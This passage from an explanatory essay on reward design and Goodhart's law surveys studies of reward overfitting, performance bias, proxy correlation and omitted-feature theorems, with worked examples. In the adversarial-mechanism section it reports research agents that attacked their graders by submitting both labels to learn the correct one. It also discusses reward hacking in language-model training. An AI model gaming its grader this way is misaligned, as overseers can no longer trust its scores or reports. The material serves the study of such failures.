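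Besides changing the best policy, shaping carries the risk that a designer will tune a reward to suit one learning algorithm and its settings when a different reward would do better across algorithms in general. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit by their definition. Participant P20, for example, first tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. When the researchers trained agents on both using DDQN, a standard algorithm, agents trained on the first reward were free of hunger for an average of about 28 steps in each 200-step episode, compared with 0.2 for those trained on the submitted one.

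The 68% of participants counted as overfitting had each tried an earlier reward that beat their final one by at least four steps per episode on at least one of three standard algorithms. Participants tried about four rewards each, and someone who submitted one of four at random would pick the best for a given algorithm only a quarter of the time. A high failure rate could therefore occur even if nobody tuned too much. It does suggest that trying rewards on one setup did little to help people find a reward that works on others.

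A separate test without human participants supports that reading. Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 reward functions for the grid world, after excluding ones that were obviously wrong, and trained agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm. They ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did on the true goal, then changed one setting and ranked them again. The setting was either the learning rate, which controls how far each experience changes the agent's estimates, or the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count.

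The four comparisons of rankings gave Kendall's tau values of 0.04, 0.07, 0.11 and 0.12, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. Even at 0.12, a reward that beats another under the first setting has only about a 56% chance of beating it under the second, ignoring ties.

Booth and colleagues also made pairwise comparisons of four learning algorithms. This took far more computing, and they used only 107 rewards, all written by participants and valid in easy layouts. Five of the six comparisons gave values between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth gave 0.25. In the most extreme case, the same reward kept the agent free of hunger for about 46 steps per episode under one algorithm and almost none under another.

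Chance exaggerates some of this, because each ranking used averages over only ten training runs, and random variation between runs pushes any correlation towards zero. When Booth and colleagues repeated the extreme case 30 times, the gap shrank but was still large, at roughly 28 steps against 3. They also confirmed other large gaps with Q-learning over 1,000 further runs, so chance cannot be the full explanation.

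In the same tests, tuning the reward did not always beat leaving it alone. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain goal, [0, 0, 1, 1]. Among the 5,196, the best at the highest discount factor was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which also depends only on hunger. For the other algorithms and settings, a different reward did best. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once to help the algorithm learn. Knox and colleagues give similar advice for driving.

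The experiment had no comparison group using another method, so it cannot show that trial and error caused the invalid rewards. It also covered only one toy task, and most participants were students with an hour to work on it. A professional team would have more time and could ask colleagues to check the numbers. But Booth's participants knew the true goal and could have entered it as the reward. A developer who wants "good advice" has no equivalent of [0, 0, 1, 1] to use as the reward or to test another reward against.

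### Choosing what to predict

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) studies the harder step of choosing a proxy when nobody can write down the goal. Its 48 participants were from science and engineering fields and had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. Each imagined working in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task the goal was to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy, and in the other it was to find students whose grades were slipping and offer them tutoring.

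The data had no column for either problem, so participants chose a target variable from ten yes-or-no survey items, using either one item or two joined with "or", which gave 55 candidates. For mental health, the items ranged from "frequently feel worried about mental health" to "frequently washing hands". The system trained a model on any candidate within moments and displayed its sensitivity, the share of students meeting the target that the model identifies. High sensitivity on a poor target is of little use, because a model that identifies most of the frequent hand-washers may still miss most of the students who need therapy.

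Every participant did both tasks, each with a different version of the interface:

| Version | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Baseline | No recommendations, only the performance of the candidates they built themselves |
| Relevance First | Candidates ranked by an automatic relevance score |
| Performance First | Candidates ranked by sensitivity |
| Pareto Front | Candidates ranked on both, starting with those that no other candidate beats on both counts |

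A language model scored relevance by measuring how similar a candidate's wording was to the goal's. Participants knew to rely on their own judgement of relevance, and nobody told them how to weigh relevance against sensitivity.

People who used Performance First or the Baseline chose targets that were easier to predict and less relevant. Guo and colleagues report the size of these differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. (By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.)

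| Comparison | Sensitivity | Relevance, by automatic score | Relevance, by participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance First minus Pareto Front | 1.13 | −1.34 | −0.84 |
| Performance First minus Relevance First | 0.84 | −1.33 | −0.78 |
| Baseline minus Pareto Front | 0.84 | −1.16 | −0.75 |

The last column is the fairest test of relevance. People who could see the automatic score chose targets that did well on it, so grading them by that score favours those two versions of the interface. Guo and colleagues therefore built a second measure from participants' own judgements of which of two candidates was more relevant. On this measure, the gaps are more than a third smaller and the Baseline gap falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.066), but all three are in the same direction.

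Guo and colleagues call this pull towards predictable targets "performance bias". The Baseline result is more worrying because those participants had no list to steer them. They started with relevant candidates and gradually moved towards ones with higher sensitivity, taking under seven minutes on average. Data scientists interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues described a similar drift in their own projects.

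Participants did not seem to notice the difference. Whichever version they had used, they rated their final choice as moderately relevant, and their confidence and satisfaction were about the same. P42, who used Performance First, was unusually open about changing a choice after seeing that other candidates had higher sensitivity. P42 looked for a justification only after seeing those figures, and after more thought decided "there's a reason that this could be relevant", which may have been correct.

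The experiment shows what people do when relevance and performance conflict, but it provides little evidence of how often the two conflict, because Guo and colleagues designed the tasks to create a conflict. For the mental health task, they picked items so that the relevant ones were harder to predict. For the academic task, they kept the same underlying data and attached new labels in an order that produced the same trade-off. The participants were also not professionals, and Guo and colleagues think that domain experts might be less willing to give up relevance for performance.

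Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025), in an earlier paper with the same title, tested the idea on 20 people, who could define a target by combining any of 52 survey items and setting a cutoff for each. When the system suggested changes ranked by performance, participants' final models scored 0.773 on F1, a measure of accuracy, compared with 0.737 when they chose the items themselves. But their targets covered only 45% of the relevant themes in the survey, compared with 57% when they chose the items themselves. Three other measures of relevance also fell, but only the fall in theme coverage was statistically significant, and one significant result out of four is weak evidence. The researchers had expected relevance not to fall because they assumed people would reject irrelevant suggestions.

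The two studies differ on how well people did without recommendations. In the smaller one, people who chose the items themselves covered more of the relevant themes than people who followed the performance ranking. In the larger one, the Baseline did about as badly as Performance First. The number of options may explain this difference, since with only 55 candidates an unaided person can quickly find the ones that score well. People in the smaller study also found it easier to reach a satisfying target with the performance ranking, but this effect did not appear in the larger study.

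Showing a relevance score reduced the bias, and 18 of the 24 people who used Pareto Front preferred it to the other version they had tried. But the score is itself a proxy, and because it agreed with people's judgements about as well as people agreed with each other, it is a fair summary of what sounds relevant. A score based on wording would probably have rated "people we hired" highly, even though that target caused the problems with Amazon's CV tool.

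### When intuition deserves trust

Neither experiment shows that intuition is useless. Guo's Baseline participants began with relevant targets and moved away from them only as the sensitivity figures came in. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career on errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied professionals whose intuition works, tried to settle the question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Although they expected to disagree, they found that they mostly agreed.

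Klein's research on fire commanders found that they usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem. More than a decade of real and simulated fires had taught them which plan to think of first. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers who asked them about specific cases found that they were using signs of infection, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. So a designer may be right that a proxy is wrong even if they cannot say why.

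Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, yet he remained just as confident in each new case.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the setting is and how much chance the person has had to learn its regularities. To learn them, a person needs frequent feedback that arrives soon enough to connect it with the judgement that led to it. A person's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable guide to its quality.

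Booth's grid world is highly regular, so the first condition holds. The second holds only in part. Participants had an hour and got quick feedback from each run, but a poor result could come from a bad reward, a bad algorithm or bad luck, and a good result might come from an easy layout. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced statisticians, including two textbook authors, how many participants various studies should have. The statisticians answered by intuition and were often wrong, although they certainly knew the relevant rules. Booth's participants made a similar mistake, although they knew that reward accumulates.

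Participants in Guo's experiment learned within moments how well a model could predict a target, but never learned whether the target identified the students who needed help. Many real projects give developers similarly uneven feedback. If Kahneman and Klein are right, practice in such projects should give developers sound intuitions about what a model can predict, but do much less to improve their judgement of which targets are worth predicting. Neither experiment tested this directly, since neither compared beginners with people who had spent years on one kind of system.

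### Choosing variables and combining them

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that people are good at choosing what goes into a score and bad at deciding how much each part should count. In one of his examples, a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors recorded features of each patient's biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating did not predict how long patients would live, but a statistical model that used the features the same doctors had recorded did.

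The formula that combines the features can even be crude. At the University of Oregon, Dawes tried to predict how professors would later rate their psychology graduate students. He used test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college. When he put the three on a common scale and weighted them equally, the total had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgements. The second figure rests on only 23 students, too few to prove much, but Dawes could cite 25 years of studies in which formulas had beaten experts using the same information.

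Dawes also applied the idea to marriage, subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they made love. Only two of the 30 couples who called themselves happy argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

This sounds encouraging for a developer who cannot measure the intended outcome, a situation Dawes discusses. An admissions committee might want students who will achieve "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define precisely and which would take at least 20 years to observe. The committee can still say which qualities probably help, and Dawes suggests adding those up instead of relying on an overall impression. Booth's results seem to confirm Dawes's view of people, since the participants knew that hunger and thirst both mattered and mostly got the numbers wrong.

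But Dawes was only predicting outcomes, and nobody was using his formula to change how people behaved. A couple who wanted to raise their marriage score could stop arguing, and might be no happier. Even keeping count can change the result. In one follow-up study that Dawes describes, a participant decided to divorce after realising that she was fighting more than loving. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recommends asking couples how happy they are before they start counting.

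Dawes says his result requires each variable to have a "conditionally monotone" relationship with the outcome, meaning that a higher value goes with a better outcome whatever the values of the other variables. In the grid world, this is probably true of agents that wander about and try things, because an agent that spends more time free of thirst has more chances to eat. It stops being true when a learning algorithm can choose any behaviour that raises the score, because an agent can also stay free of thirst by standing at the water instead of eating. The condition only has to hold among the cases that turn up when the variables are used for prediction, but it has to hold across everything the system could learn to do when they are used as an objective.

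One of Booth's participants, P23, happened to test a reward that weights hunger and thirst almost equally. Giving half a point for being free of hunger and half a point for being free of thirst produces [0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], and P23's reward differs from this by only 0.05 in the first number. It might have worked well for ranking agents that someone else had trained. But when it is the objective and food and water are in opposite corners, the best policy is for the agent to stay at the water and remain hungry.

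## Why a correlated signal fails when it is optimised

Designers usually trust a proxy because it tracked the intended outcome in ordinary data, such as replies that staff had already written. Correlation, the usual measure of how closely two quantities track each other, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. A correlation describes only the cases it was calculated from, and it may not hold among the high-scoring cases that result from selecting or training by the proxy.

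*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) identifies four mechanisms by which optimising a correlated signal can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together but call for different precautions.

### Regressional: selecting the noise as well

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. The coach will find some good players, because height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. This is an example of the regressional mechanism as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, in which anyone who selects by an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal.

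A simple case shows how large the effect is. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus independent noise, and both value and noise follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Because the two have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so an option that scores *p* has an expected true value of *p*/2.

Suppose a developer scores ten options and keeps the top one. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18. The expected value of that option is half of this, or about 1.09.

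| Options scored | Average top score | Expected value of the top scorer | Expected value of the truly best option | Chance that the top score is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 99.9% |

The chance in the last column is *n*/(*n* + 1) for *n* options. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) calls this kind of loss an "overfitting tax": the more candidates a search ranks, the more likely the top one is to be overrated. A developer who compares 1,000 options still gets more than twice the value of one who compares ten, but would be wrong to expect 4.58 and plan around it.

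*Embedded Agency* suggests that this mechanism is the easiest to beat and that the remedy is to "just use Bayes", which here means multiplying each score by the share of its variance that comes from value. This lowers the forecasts without changing the ranking if every score is equally noisy, but it can change the winner if some scores are noisier than others. For example, if value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an option that scores 3 with a noise variance of 4 has an expected value of 0.6, while one that scores 2 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.

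Selecting for high scores also weakens the correlation between score and value among the options chosen. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 among all options, 0.38 among the top 10% and 0.25 among the top 0.1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign because the expected value keeps rising as the correlation weakens. They prove that it also holds when value and noise are correlated, provided that the two are jointly normal and value varies more than noise.

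*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post about Garrabrant's original list, objects that the regressional mechanism is just the error in any imperfect measure, whereas Goodhart's law should cover things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection is fair about proxy failure, since a higher score in this example always means a higher expected value.

### Extremal: leaving the range where the signal worked

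Near the ground, wind tends to get stronger with height, so someone looking for strong wind could use height as a proxy. That relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure "extremal" when selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship no longer holds.

The world may behave differently there, as with the wind, or the designer may have relied on an approximation that was good enough for the available data. Suppose that adding *x* units of detail to an answer is worth *x* − *x*²/20 (an invented formula), and that the developer has only seen answers with between 0 and 2 units, evenly spread. In that range, the correlation between detail and value is above 0.999. But value peaks at 10 units, returns to zero at 20, and falls to −15 at 30.

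*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of language model training. Early in training, high reward correlates with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial features.

### Three outputs and a falling λ

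*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a model can produce three outputs. The developer wants acceptable outputs, but the reward is 0.6 × acceptability + 0.4 × a spurious score for some feature that people happened to reward.

| Output | Starting probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
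| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 at the starting probabilities, so a designer who sampled the model's outputs would think the reward was a good proxy for acceptability.

Developers often train a language model to raise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, averaged over the new model's outputs. The best policy under this trade-off follows an exponential reweighting rule:

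new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

A smaller λ weakens the penalty on departures and so increases optimisation pressure. For any two outputs, the rule multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(difference in reward / λ). The good output's reward is 0.14 higher than the fair one's, while the poor output's is only 0.02 higher than the good one's. At λ = 0.1 the multipliers are about 4.1 and 1.2, so most of the probability that moves goes from fair to good. At λ = 0.005 the multiplier for poor over good is exp(4), or about 55, which is enough to outweigh the poor output's low initial probability.

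| λ | Good | Fair | Poor | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 52.3% | 45.5% | 2.2% | 0.557 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

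Gans works out the starting point and the limit, where acceptability falls to 0.4, and the rows between them follow from the rule. As λ falls, acceptability peaks near λ = 0.035, then drops below its starting level at about λ = 0.008. The average reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see no reason to stop.

Picking the highest-scoring of several outputs has the same result. The poor output appears in about 18% of batches of ten and about 87% of batches of 100, and it is picked whenever it appears.

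### Causal: acting on the signal

Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure causal when the person using the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher who changes pupils' grades makes them a worse measure of learning without teaching the pupils anything. The support company in the invented example could cause the same kind of failure by closing silent tickets after an hour instead of a week. Same-day closures would rise sharply, but no more faults would be fixed.

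The intervention can also be well meant. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two tests on which pupils' scores are correlated, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, pupils no longer differ in that skill, and a score on one test predicts the score on the other less well. This can happen without extreme scores, since changing a C to a B is enough.

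A system trained by reinforcement learning can produce whatever features earn reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) supposes that informative answers are both longer and better, so a reward model learns to reward length. Choosing the longest of ten answers people have already written might still yield an informative one, but a system that learns to write at length can add words without adding information.

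### Adversarial: other people's goals

The adversarial mechanism requires someone whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the proxy, and whose actions break the proxy's link with the intended outcome. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders could break the link between dead cobras and fewer live ones just by pursuing the bounty, without wanting more cobras in the streets.

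An adversary can also exploit a measure without being paid. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law, a regulator selects cases using a measure that equals the regulator's goal plus some error. An agent who knows this can favour cases where a large error goes together with something the agent wants. When the regulator picks the high scorers, it also selects for what the agent wants.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial effects, because their models were not capable enough. They warned that their results might stop holding once models became more capable. By 2026, some systems had attacked their graders. Akhbari describes research agents that submitted both possible labels for a test example and compared the scores to learn which was correct. Those agents are more like the cobra breeders than like random noise, so a calculation based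 on random noise would badly underestimate how often they find an error in the score.

### When extreme scores come mostly from error

Stronger selection always helped in the regressional example, but that depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of exceeding a level *x* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A very large sum of two heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one enormous term rather than two fairly large ones.

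Value is again standard normal, but the error now follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve with heavy tails. Its variance is 3, so the natural comparison is with normal error of variance 3. In both cases the correlation between score and value is 0.5.

| Option's score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
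|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 7.50 | 0.13 |

At a score of 3, the proxy with heavy-tailed error is the better guide. At 30 it is almost useless, because an error of 30 is rare but still far more likely than a value of even 6. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the threshold for selection rises, the expected value of the selected options falls to that of a random option. The proof assumes that value and error are independent, that value has a finite average, and that the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than value's. If value is also heavy-tailed, as profits from trading shares can be, the result depends on which tail is heavier.

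A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Suppose a policy gives a total probability of *c*/*t* to outputs whose reward is above a very high threshold *t*. These outputs contribute at least *c* to the average reward. The KL divergence is *c*/*t* times a logarithm that grows too slowly to matter when the tail is heavy, so it shrinks towards zero as *t* rises. With the Student's *t* distribution above, a threshold of one million and *c* = 10, the policy produces such an output once in 100,000 times. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, while the divergence is only about 0.0003. Nearly all the policy's outputs are unchanged, so value barely changes if it is light-tailed. This result does not require value and error to be independent.

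The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case value might grow too.

They also checked whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails. They generated 16,000 outputs with the language model Llama 7B-chat and scored them with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add only 0.026 to the average reward, at a divergence of 13.35, which is a much smaller gain relative to divergence than in the heavy-tailed case. So the theorem's main condition probably fails for this model, although they measured the tail of the reward and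 could only infer the tail of the error. A few experiments on small open models from 2024 or earlier are also weak evidence about the graders that developers use now.

Light tails are not enough to make a proxy safe, because the theorems that suggest they are assume that error is independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues admit seems false in practice. They give a counterexample in which value is standard normal and error is zero, except for options whose value lies between −1 and 1, which get normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is right on average at every level of value. But to score 10, an option outside the middle band needs a value of 10, while one inside it needs an error of only about 9, which is far more likely. Nearly all the highest scorers therefore come from the middle band. Kwa and colleagues say the expected value of the highest scorers tends to 0 as the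 score rises. It should tend to 1, because options near the top of the band need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score, but in either case stronger selection eventually stops helping.

If a proxy's errors depend on the goal, optimising the proxy can be harmful rather than just useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. The expected value of the goal then falls towards its minimum as selection gets stronger.

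One response to the KL result is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which can give a much larger penalty for making a rare output common. If this divergence has a fixed limit and the tail is "sub-Weibull", the average reward cannot grow without bound. The sub-Weibull condition allows some heavy tails but excludes those that fall off as a power of *x*, such as the tail of the *t* distribution above. A bound on reward also does not guarantee that value will rise.

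### What a high correlation allows a designer to infer

A high correlation before optimisation is good evidence that options with higher scores tend to be better among cases like those in the sample. That is a reason to use the proxy for mild selection. It would also be a reason to use it for strong selection if value and error were jointly normal, but the correlation cannot show whether they are.

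*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective a developer can be when choosing options by a correlated proxy. When errors follow a power law, it suggests that a correlation of 0.9 may justify choosing only the top half or so of the options, and 0.99 the top 14%. Safely picking the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995. When value and error are normal and the correlation is 0.99, the paper's formula implies that the proxy remains informative until the developer is choosing roughly one option in 50 billion. These are rules of thumb for independent errors, but they show that the safe degree of selection depends heavily on how the errors are distributed.

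Gans's example is just as sensitive. If the poor output's spurious score were 0.9 instead of 1.0, its reward would be 0.60 and the good output would have the highest reward, so any amount of optimisation would improve acceptability. The correlation before training would be 0.91 instead of 0.88, and no designer would expect opposite results from such similar figures. The designer might not see the poor output. If it made up 0.1% of outputs, a random sample of 1,000 would miss it 37% of the time.

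Traffic simulations are a less artificial example. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) describes a policy that optimised average speed and did worse than typical human drivers on the true reward, which depends on commute times. The paper therefore defines a proxy's correlation relative to a particular base policy, because the correlation may be different under another policy.

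Measuring the correlation again after training does not reliably detect reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022) did this in four environments and found a negative correlation in only one, although reward hacking also occurred where the correlation was positive. The correlation was generally lower for the trained policies than for early ones but still high. A correlation across one policy's runs compares those runs only with each other, so it can stay positive even if all of them are worse than an earlier policy's runs.

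A developer can learn more by measuring the intended outcome on the outputs that optimisation favours and comparing the average with the one from before optimisation. The support company could make its follow-up calls only to users who received the top-scoring replies. A few dozen calls could reveal a large drop in solved problems that the company might not have predicted from thousands of ordinary conversations before training.

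## What theory says about objectives that leave something out

A proxy can fail even if it contains no error. Suppose a city cares about both its residents' happiness and the beauty of its streets, but maximises only happiness, which it measures perfectly. It will cut spending on beauty whenever the money would raise happiness more if spent elsewhere.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of omission mathematically. In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature the designer cares about, and more of any feature is better if the others stay the same. Each feature uses up limited resources and has a minimum value. The robot's objective, called the proxy, depends on only some of the features, and the rest are "unmentioned". The robot changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

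Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality. In a simulation, total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting level. Rewarding any other pair of features had the same result.

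Adding features to the proxy helps in this example. If no feature can fall below zero and the proxy is a plain sum, optimising a proxy with one feature gives a total value of 10. Two features give 14.1, three give 17.3 and all four give 20. But even with three features in the proxy, the fourth ends at zero.

### Why unmentioned features fall to their floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its floor in that state. The proof is short:

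1. Suppose the robot settles on a state in which an unmentioned feature, such as beauty, is above its floor.
2. It could reduce beauty slightly. The proxy ignores beauty, so the score would stay the same.
3. Beauty uses resources, so the reduction would free some of them.
4. The robot could spend those resources on a feature that the proxy includes, which would raise the score.
5. The state therefore did not have the highest possible score, and the robot would not have settled on it.

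This argument holds even if the measurement has no noise, whereas selection can favour lucky errors only when there is noise. But it assumes that the robot can reduce one feature without affecting the others. If ugly streets made people unhappy, cutting beauty would lower the happiness score and step 2 would fail. An assistant's honesty might be partly protected in this way if users who catch it lying stop clicking approval.

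The theorem also covers a proxy that contains nothing the designer values. Suppose a designer wants *x* but rewards *y* because the two have usually been correlated. Then *x* is a feature the objective leaves out, and optimisation reduces it to its minimum. Neth offers this in *Against Proxy Optimization* as one explanation of why correlations disappear under optimisation.

### When the final state is worse than the start

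A feature at its floor is not necessarily a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves note that such a state may not even be suboptimal. Neth illustrates what can happen with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state divides the resources evenly, with both features at about 3.32 and a total value of about 6.64. The proxy counts only *x*, so the robot ends with *y* = 0 and 2^*x* = 19, which makes *x* and the total value both about 4.25.

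The model does not fix the route, but the robot might take this one from a starting point of (3, 3):

| Step | *x* | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spend the unused resources on *x* | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Cut *y* to 2 | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Cut *y* to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Cut *y* to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

In the last step, the robot gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness. It makes even that trade because the proxy doesn't include beauty.

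If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the robot has more unused resources and can raise *x* to 4 without changing *y*, which takes the total value from 4 to 6. The total then declines as before, but only to 4.25. Optimising the same proxy just as hard therefore slightly improves this world, whereas it harmed the one that was already fairly good.

Neth proposes measuring the loss against either the best possible state or the starting state. Against the best possible state, the loss is 2.40 from both starting points. Against the starting state, there is a loss of 1.75 from (3, 3) and a gain of 0.25 from (2, 2). A designer should give up at most 2.40 in value to discover the true value function and maximise that instead.

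This model covers only proxies that omit a feature, but the example is easy to extend to proxies that include every feature with the wrong weights. Suppose the proxy is *x* + *wy*, where the correct *w* is 1. When *w* is one half, the final value is 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. When *w* is one tenth, the final value is 5.05. When *w* is below one nineteenth, the robot drives *y* to zero, exactly as if the proxy had left it out. This is a reason to worry about driving rewards that give collisions a tiny weight, as the one in the CARLA paper did.

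### Compactness and its problems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy does harm. For any level of value, the set of states that reach that level within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction will either use up the resources or reduce value below that level.

They prove that compactness holds exactly when incomplete proxies can do unlimited harm. For any incomplete proxy and any level of value, however low, optimisation will eventually push true value to that level or below it if a feature the proxy omits can fall low enough. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10 instead of 0, the robot would end with a total value of about −5.7.

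Neth thinks the compactness condition is too weak in one respect, because the harm depends on how low the floors are. The example satisfies compactness, yet a robot starting from (2, 2) does no harm, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Compactness alone therefore does not show that optimising the proxy will make things worse in a particular real case.

It is also too strong, because it excludes any value function that has a lower limit. If that limit is zero, for example, the set of feasible states worth at least zero includes every feasible state. That set is not compact, because features can fall without limit once their floors are ignored. To show why this matters, Neth passes *x* + *y* through an S-shaped function that keeps values between 0 and 1. States keep the same order, and the robot still lowers value from 0.998 to 0.986 when it starts at (3, 3), but compactness no longer holds.

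Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when the harm can be unlimited, which is possible only if there is no limit to how bad things can get. Most developers have the more modest worry that their system will leave things worse than they were before.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth suggests two other conditions. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every state with the highest true value has at least one unmentioned feature above its floor. Optimising the proxy drives all the unmentioned features to their floors, so it cannot reach a best state when this condition holds. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, and finds it implausible that the ideal settlement would leave everyone the proxy omits with nothing.

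The condition can fail, and then the omission may be harmless. Neth gives an example in a footnote where value is *x* + 2*y* and the limit is 2^(*x*+3) + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so a given amount of *x* adds less value than the same amount of *y* and uses more of the limit. The best state has *x* at zero, so a designer who leaves *x* out of the proxy and maximises *y* still reaches it.

Minimal Balance shows only that the outcome will not be ideal. Actual Balance compares it with the starting state and holds if some unmentioned feature meets two requirements:

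- it is above its floor at the start
- every achievable state in which it is at its floor is worse than the start

Optimisation reduces that feature to its minimum, so the final state must be worse than the starting state. Any world that satisfies Actual Balance also satisfies Minimal Balance, because a best state is at least as good as the starting state and so cannot have that feature at its minimum.

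In the example, no achievable state with beauty at zero is worth more than 4.25. That is less than 6, so Actual Balance holds at the starting point (3, 3), but it is more than 4, so Actual Balance fails at (2, 2).

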